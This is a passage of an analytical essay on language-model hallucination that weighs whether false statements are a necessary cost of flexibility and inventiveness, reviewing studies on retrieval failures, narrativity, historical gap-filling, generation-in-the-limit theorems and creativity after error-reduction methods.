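A model can also give a false answer when the question contains the information needed, rather than asking for a fact the model never learned. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The correct answer is 1. They attribute the error to models receiving text as tokens such as "EEP" and "SEE" instead of letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that reasons before answering, spelled out the word and counted correctly.

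In October 2026, Kim, Gal and colleagues proposed a test in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* to distinguish facts a model lacks from facts it fails to use. If a model answers a question wrongly, they ask it again with different wording, instructions and sampling settings, without adding hints. If any version produces the right answer, the fact was accessible, and they call the original error a "semantic illusion". If every version produces a confident wrong answer, they call the error a "confabulation", a narrower use of the word than usual. If no version produces the right answer but at least one makes the model express uncertainty, they don't count the error as a hallucination.

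The test resembles Robins's distinction between misremembering and confabulating, except that it measures whether a model can retrieve information, not whether it has kept any. The labels depend on how many rewordings the researchers try. As they tried more, they reclassified roughly a fifth of the supposed confabulations as semantic illusions, although the labels became fairly stable after about ten rewordings.

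Lucky guesses could also make a missing fact look accessible. A model that picked a new date at random for each of 30 rewordings would hit the right birthday at least once about 8% of the time. Luck probably doesn't explain most of the semantic illusions, because the typical question of this kind got a correct answer on 13% to 17% of its rewordings, while random guesses at a birthday would be right only 0.3% of the time. But on a yes-or-no question, a few rewordings would almost guarantee at least one correct guess, so researchers can learn little about such questions from this test.

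Kim and colleagues used these labels to re-evaluate 14 published methods of detecting or reducing hallucinations in two models. The methods that reduce errors worked much better on semantic illusions than on confabulations, as one would expect if semantic illusions need only a better prompt and confabulations need new information. But confabulations remained the hardest errors to correct even when the method supplied outside knowledge, which is surprising if the model only lacks the fact. Some of the questions may be unclear, or the model may fail to use that knowledge.

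A model that confidently gives a false birthday, but then answers "I don't know" when the instructions invite it to, would fall into the group that Kim and colleagues exclude. Those answers are particularly interesting for step 4 because a small change of instructions is enough to prevent the false statement, even though the fact may well be missing.

### Which causes are costs of flexibility

A language model can give a false birthday for several reasons at once. It may lack the information, the tests may reward guessing, an internal check may fail, or the model may wrongly combine pieces of what it has learned.

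A base model can produce a date even when it lacks the information. Its flexibility explains this ability but not the missing information, since a printed directory lacks facts too. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that only repeated its training documents would make no errors if those documents were accurate. It also could not write anything new. To do that, a base model must give some probability to statements it has never seen, and when no pattern separates the true ones from the false, some of that probability goes to falsehoods. Step 4 is therefore largely right for base models.

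The argument that errors are a by-product of a useful ability is much weaker for chatbots, because their incentive to guess comes from how people choose to score them. When the prompt didn't mention scoring, GPT-5 answered 44% of the SimpleQA questions wrongly. When the prompt stated a rule equivalent to losing one point per wrong answer, the gap between its right and wrong answers rose from 5 to 18 percentage points. GPT-5 got only 50% right even when told to make its best guess, so under the scoring rule its wrong answers probably fell to 32% or fewer. The model itself was unchanged, so it was still just as capable of producing new sentences.

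A failed check isn't a drawback of flexibility in the same sense either, though improving the check can lose useful facts. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the unknown-name feature, the model also refused to answer a question about a famous basketball player. The consistency check in the *Nature* experiment reduced Gemini 3 Pro's correct answers by 10 percentage points. Neither experiment measured whether the models became worse at inventing stories or ideas.

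Han, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Cognitive Mapping of Learning by Thinking Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, suggest a more basic problem, which is that the same system produces and checks the answer. They report no new experiments, and the consistency check counts against a strong version of their claim, since it used the same model to produce and judge answers and still cut Gemini's wrong answers from 28% to 9%. The check works because guesses tend to vary, so it would have caught DeepSeek-V3, which gave three different dates, but not a model that answered 15 June every time.

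Mistaken recombination is the closest counterpart to the human by-product claim, but it has the least direct evidence here. When Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT for the title of Kalai's dissertation, it answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning". The real title is "Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning". The invented title looks like a blend of real topics in his field, but it could also be a general guess at what such a dissertation might be called. The birthday would be easier to investigate. If 15 June is the birthday of another computer scientist with a similar name, DeepSeek-V3 might have made the same kind of mistake as the person who remembers the wrong friend at a dinner in Rome. Kalai and colleagues do not report checking whose birthdays the three dates were.

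## Would removing false statements make language models less inventive?

Step 5 of the argument is that nobody can remove a language model's false statements without making it less flexible, and that these statements are therefore worth tolerating. Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024) give the clearest defence of this position in *Confabulation*. They argue that false output is a potential resource, and that developers who try to eliminate it may also eliminate abilities central to communication.

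### False replies that read more like stories

Sui and colleagues define confabulation as an impulse to arrange information into a self-consistent story, inventing plausible details where real ones are missing. If that is what models do, their false text should read more like a story than their true text. To test this, the researchers took three existing collections of conversational replies. In FaithDial and BEGIN, annotators had labelled the replies for hallucination, while HaluEval pairs true replies with hallucinated ones generated by ChatGPT. They scored each reply for "narrativity", or how much it resembles a story. The score is the probability that the text is a story, as estimated by a neural network that was trained on Reddit posts experts had sorted into stories and non-stories.

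| Collection | Who wrote the hallucinated replies | Hallucinated (mean) | Partly hallucinated (mean) | True (mean) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FaithDial | People | 0.620 | 0.606 | 0.518 |
| BEGIN | People and older language models | 0.658 | 0.612 | 0.561 |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT | 0.655 | no such label | 0.638 |

The hallucinated replies had the highest average score in every collection, but by very different margins. If the scores roughly follow bell curves, a randomly chosen hallucinated reply would outscore a randomly chosen true one about 65% of the time in FaithDial and BEGIN, but only about 53% of the time in HaluEval, where 50% would mean no difference. HaluEval is the most relevant of the three because a chatbot wrote all its false replies. Among its highest-scoring replies, the true ones were, if anything, slightly more story-like, with the top quarter of true replies starting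 at 0.768 and the top quarter of false ones at 0.759.

The FaithDial result is larger, but it describes how people write. In that collection, the label "hallucination" also covers replies that go beyond a source text, so some of them may be true, like the translation that turned a creek into a large creek. The replies that count as true include some that annotators called "generic" or "uncooperative". A reply such as "That's interesting" contains nothing false, but it also contains little invention.

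The researchers also scored coherence, using a network that had learned to recognise conversations with deliberately garbled content. More story-like replies tended to be more coherent, but the relationship was extremely weak, with a fit of 0.004 on a scale from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect one). The researchers state in their summary that hallucinated replies were more coherent than true ones, but they only analysed how coherence related to how story-like a reply was and did not compare the two kinds of reply.

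The rest of their case comes from research on people. They cite the communication scholar Walter Fisher, who held that people communicate mainly through stories and judge a story by whether it is consistent and fits their experience. They also describe how telling stories helps patients make sense of traumatic events, and cite studies in which stories persuaded people better than structured arguments did, particularly on health topics.

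All this may be true of stories in general without being true of false ones. A patient can tell the story of her own illness without inventing any of it. If stories persuade people about health better than arguments do, a false medical claim is more dangerous when it is told as a story than when it is badly written. Sui and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested whether people benefit more from story-like confabulations than from plainer factual answers. Such a test would be much more relevant to step 5 than narrativity scores are.

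### Filling gaps in historical lives

Sui, Duede and colleagues (2025) later looked for a task in which invented details could be useful in *Critical Confabulation*, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. They took the idea from Saidiya Hartman, a scholar of African American studies who writes speculative accounts of people whom archives barely mention, such as enslaved women. She calls this practice "critical fabulation". It stays within the surviving evidence and does not present speculation as fact.

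The researchers used a digital archive of writing by Black authors, much of it never widely distributed. They searched the public training data of the OLMo-2 family of models and discarded documents and names that appeared in it often, which left 156 people. They then used OpenAI's o3 model to turn the documents about each person into a timeline, typically of six one-sentence events. Experts who checked 30 of the timelines judged 98.3% of the events correct, though a third of the timelines lacked some of the person's most significant events.

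In the test, the researchers hid one event from a timeline and asked a model to supply it, given the other events and the missing event's date range. In a made-up example, a woman starts teaching in Georgia in 1921 and speaks at a union meeting in Chicago in 1930, and the model has to say what happened in 1924. Another network compared each answer with the real event, and the researchers counted the answer as correct if the two were similar enough. They set the cut-off to agree as well as possible with a history student's judgements.

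GPT-5-chat did best, getting 51.0% of the events right with the basic prompt and 59.7% with a more elaborate prompt and a hint about the type of event. Most models stayed below 50%. Models were best at describing people's roles, such as a job (44.8% on average), and worst at reconstructing their thoughts and opinions (24.9%), which leave fewer traces in the surrounding events.

These results are little evidence that false statements are useful, because the models scored points for getting close to the truth. The test rewards informed guessing, and a model that knew every missing event would score 100% without inventing anything. Sui and colleagues also report that prompts that push models towards hallucination reliably improve performance, but one of their six added prompts, which they adapted from HaluEval, lowered every model's score. GPT-5-chat's score fell from 51.0% to 35.9%. More random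 sampling didn't help either. A temperature of 1.2 reduced accuracy by an average of 2.3 percentage points compared with always choosing the most probable token.

Openly labelled speculation is also probably not confabulation, since the model does not present it as fact. "She may have moved north to look for work" leaves the reader free to weigh the suggestion, even if the woman in fact stayed in Georgia, whereas "She moved north in 1924" presents the move as settled. A historian who asks for three possibilities and labels them as such can use the model's inventiveness without accepting any false assertion.

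However, the label is easy to lose, because the models in this experiment wrote plain one-line events that counted as speculation only because the researchers had asked for speculation. If someone copied such a line into an encyclopedia, it would become a false claim about a real person. Sui and colleagues plan to add a record of where each statement came from, and the practice probably isn't safe without one.

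### Learning from true examples alone

Mathematical work on language generation gives step 5 firmer support. It starts from a simplified learner that receives true statements one at a time and has to produce new ones. The learner has a list of infinite candidate sets. One contains exactly the true statements, but the learner isn't told which. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved in 2024 that some learner can always reach a point after which everything it produces is new and true, as long as the candidate sets can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Their method uses smaller and smaller sets, so it may leave out many truths.

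In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) asked whether a learner could avoid this loss by achieving both validity, which means producing nothing false, and breadth, which means being able to produce every true statement it has not yet seen. They proved that for most interesting collections of candidates, no learner that writes one token at a time can eventually have both. In a second 2024 paper, *On Characterizations for Language Generation*, they removed the restriction on the type of learner.

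*Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (Charikar and Pabbaraju, 2024) gives a simple example of why it is hard to avoid errors without losing breadth. Suppose the true set is either all the whole numbers 1, 2, 3, ... or all of them except one, and the learner has seen 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 and 7. Producing 4 would be an error if 4 is the missing number, but leaving it out would sacrifice breadth if no number is missing. Seeing 4 would show that it belongs to the set, but however long the learner goes without seeing it, it can't rule out that 4 will appear later.

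An awkward teacher can exploit this by withholding 1 and showing 2, 3, 4 and so on. Since 1 might be the missing number, a learner that achieves both aims must at some point exclude it. The teacher then shows 1, withholds the smallest number not yet shown, and waits for the learner to exclude that one too. If the teacher repeats this forever, every number is eventually shown, so none was missing, yet the learner has wrongly excluded a number infinitely many times.

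The theorem leads to the same conclusion. Validity and breadth are possible together only if the candidates meet a condition that Dana Angluin formulated in 1980. Each candidate set must contain a finite sample, called a tell-tale, that is not fully contained in any smaller candidate inside that set. The set of all whole numbers has no tell-tale, because any finite sample leaves out some number, and the candidate that lacks only that number still contains the whole sample.

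In this case, though, the learner gives up very little. It can exclude the smallest number it has not seen and allow all the others. After 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 and 7, it excludes 4. If 4 then appears, it excludes 8 instead. Once it has seen every number below the one that is actually missing, it makes no more errors. But it may have to keep revising its set forever. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that a learner that must eventually settle on a final set cannot achieve even this weaker kind of breadth, which allows it to omit any finite number of truths.

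Richer collections are harder. The regular languages, which are basic patterns in strings of symbols, are far simpler than human languages, but no learner can avoid false output on all of them while leaving out only finitely many valid strings.

### What counterexamples change

The obstacle disappears if the learner also sees false statements labelled as false. In the whole-number case, it can start by assuming that no number is missing. If it then sees "4 is not in the set", it excludes 4 and is right from then on, so it changes its guess at most once.

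A similar method works for any list of candidates. The learner uses the first candidate that fits all the labelled examples so far. Any wrong candidate will eventually conflict with an example, either a true one it leaves out or a false one it includes. If the learner sees only true examples, a candidate that contains all the truths and some falsehoods never conflicts with any of them, which is why the awkward teacher could keep winning.

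Kalavasis and colleagues suggest that feedback after pretraining, in which people mark some of a model's answers as wrong, can play this role. This is reasonable, but their proof assumes that the learner eventually sees every falsehood labelled as false. Human raters see only a tiny fraction of what a model could say, so a real model has to generalise from the corrections it gets.

This obstacle does not arise for some kinds of fact, such as birthdays. Each person has only one, so two different complete lists of the same people's birthdays always disagree, and neither can contain the other. Angluin's condition therefore holds automatically. DeepSeek-V3's three wrong dates for Kalai's birthday need another explanation, such as the missing information that Kalai and colleagues describe.

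Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, examine how much a learner must give up when it has only true examples. In their setup, the learner produces one new statement for each one it sees. If someone ranks the true statements, for instance by importance, a learner that eventually produces nothing false can always cover at least half of the ranking in the long run. Even a learner that knew the true set from the start could not guarantee more, because the source of the examples can present the other half first. By this measure, not knowing the true set does not reduce the coverage a learner can guarantee.

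Avoiding falsehoods can still reduce variety among particular kinds of statements. Suppose the statements lie along a line, with similar ones close together. For some collections, a learner that avoids falsehoods cannot guarantee that it will produce any fixed share of the statements in every long stretch of the line. The equivalent would be a language model that writes well about most subjects but almost never covers some topic or uses some style.

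These results make it plausible that a model that learned only from true text would have to give up some breadth, but breadth is different from inventiveness. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's learner never stops producing new statements, and after some point all of them are true. It may be unable to produce every true statement, but inventive people can't do that either. The proofs also concern unlimited examples given in the least helpful order, so they can't be used to estimate what an actual chatbot would lose if it made fewer errors.

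### Creativity tests after error reduction

In *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025) measured language models' creativity with and without each of three methods that other researchers had developed to reduce false statements. They expected the methods to make models less creative in general.

In chain of verification, the model drafts an answer, writes questions to check it, answers them and then revises the draft. Retrieval adds relevant documents to the prompt. Contrastive decoding changes how the model chooses each token, favouring tokens whose probability rises between an early layer of the model and the last one.

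In a made-up example, a model has to name the capital of Washington State. Its last layer gives "Olympia" (the right answer) a probability of 0.5 and "Seattle" 0.4, while an early layer gave them 0.1 and 0.4. Subtracting the logarithms of the early probabilities from those of the late ones is equivalent to dividing the late probabilities by the early ones, which gives 5 for Olympia and 1 for Seattle. If these are the only two candidates, Olympia's probability becomes 5/6, or 83%, and Seattle's falls to 17%. The method might therefore reduce variety as well as errors, because it can make the model much less likely to choose its second option.

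One of the two creativity tests, NeoCoder, consists of 199 programming problems with up to five added restrictions on the techniques a solution may use. It measures divergent thinking as the share of techniques in the model's program that appear in none of about 30 human solutions to the same problem. If a program uses five techniques and two are new, it scores 0.4. In the other test, CS4, the model writes stories that must satisfy between 7 and 39 requirements. CS4 measures diversity by how rarely a story repeats short sequences of words.

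The researchers tested three LLaMA models with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters, Mistral 7B and Qwen-Coder 7B on NeoCoder. They also ran the story test on three of these models. The table shows how the method changed each model's divergent scores.

| Method | Programming | Stories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chain of verification | Up to +12.5% for LLaMA 1B; +2% to +4% for LLaMA 8B and Qwen-Coder; −3% to +2% for Mistral | +5% to +8% for LLaMA 1B and 8B; about +2% for Mistral |
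| Contrastive decoding | Mostly −2.5% to −0.5%; one rise to about +3% for Mistral | As low as −8% for LLaMA 1B; −3% to −2% for LLaMA 8B and Mistral |
| Retrieval | Between about −5% and +3%, with no consistent direction | Not tested |

Most of these effects are small. A 2.5% drop would lower a score from 0.40 to 0.39. None of the methods changed convergent scores much. These scores measure whether programs are correct and follow the restrictions, and whether stories are coherent and meet the requirements.

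The results were mixed, but chain of verification raised the creativity scores, which counts against the idea that every method of reducing false statements must also reduce creativity. However, Banerjee and colleagues did not measure how many false statements each method removed from these models, which weakens this evidence. Verification may have removed few errors, and it may have raised creativity simply because the model got a second attempt. The retrieval result is also hard to interpret, because the system searched coding tutorials that often had little to do with the problems.

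The creativity scores also have weaknesses. The programming score counts unusual techniques even in programs that don't work. A string of random words would get a nearly perfect story score because it would almost never repeat a sequence. A method that makes a model's output stranger could therefore raise both scores without making the model more inventive in any useful sense.

The researchers also looked at why contrastive decoding lowered the scores. They found that activity in early layers predicted unusual programs better than activity in later layers, so a method that penalizes tokens for scoring highly in early layers might suppress useful variety. When they strengthened the five layers that best predicted creativity and weakened the five that predicted it worst, divergent scores rose and convergent scores did not fall. They did not check whether the altered models made more false statements.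 If the models did, this method would trade accuracy for creativity, though other methods might avoid that.

A better test would apply one method of reducing false statements at several strengths to the same model, and measure both its false answers to factual questions and the quality of its fiction. Some methods should reduce errors without making the fiction worse. For example, GPT-5 gave fewer wrong answers when Kalai and colleagues told it that errors would lose points, and anyone who wants a story can leave that instruction out.

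### Inventing and asserting

Arguments for step 5 tend to conflate three claims: that the ability to invent is valuable, that it produces false assertions as a by-product, and that the false assertions are themselves valuable.

Few people dispute that the ability to invent is valuable. Sui and colleagues list the discovery of new proteins, inspiration for creative writing and new legal analogies among the benefits of hallucination. But a proposed protein is a design that a laboratory can test, and a short story doesn't claim that its events happened, so neither is a false assertion. An invented legal case in a court filing would be a false assertion, but an openly hypothetical case would serve the lawyer at least as well.

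If the research on human memory is relevant to any of the three claims, it is relevant to the by-product claim. Carpenter and Schacter's participants gained something by linking two people through a shared toy, but nothing by remembering the wrong couch in a room. The false memory was at most a harmful side effect of the inference, and people accept such a side effect only if they can't get the benefit without it.

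To show that false assertions are themselves valuable, researchers would have to find that people do better after reading a false assertion than after reading a true answer, a labelled guess or "I don't know". Neither paper by Sui and colleagues contains this comparison.

Defenders' best reply is that invention is hard to separate from assertion in practice. A model produces both by the same process and often can't identify which of its statements are inventions. Any check that removes unsupported statements will also remove some good ideas, because a correct new hypothesis has no source to support it at first. Banerjee and colleagues similarly note that the leaps behind scientific hypotheses can resemble what people would otherwise label hallucination. Checks also discard ordinary truths, as the consistency check on Gemini 3 Pro did. Training a model to be cautious about facts might also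 make its fiction more cautious.

Lost inventiveness is a good objection to any system that deletes whatever it cannot confirm, but a much weaker one to a system that keeps the idea and changes how the model presents it. A chemist who asks for 20 possible reasons why a reaction failed expects most of them to be wrong, so labeling them as guesses doesn't make the list less useful to her. Presenting one of them as already confirmed by experiment could waste months of her work.
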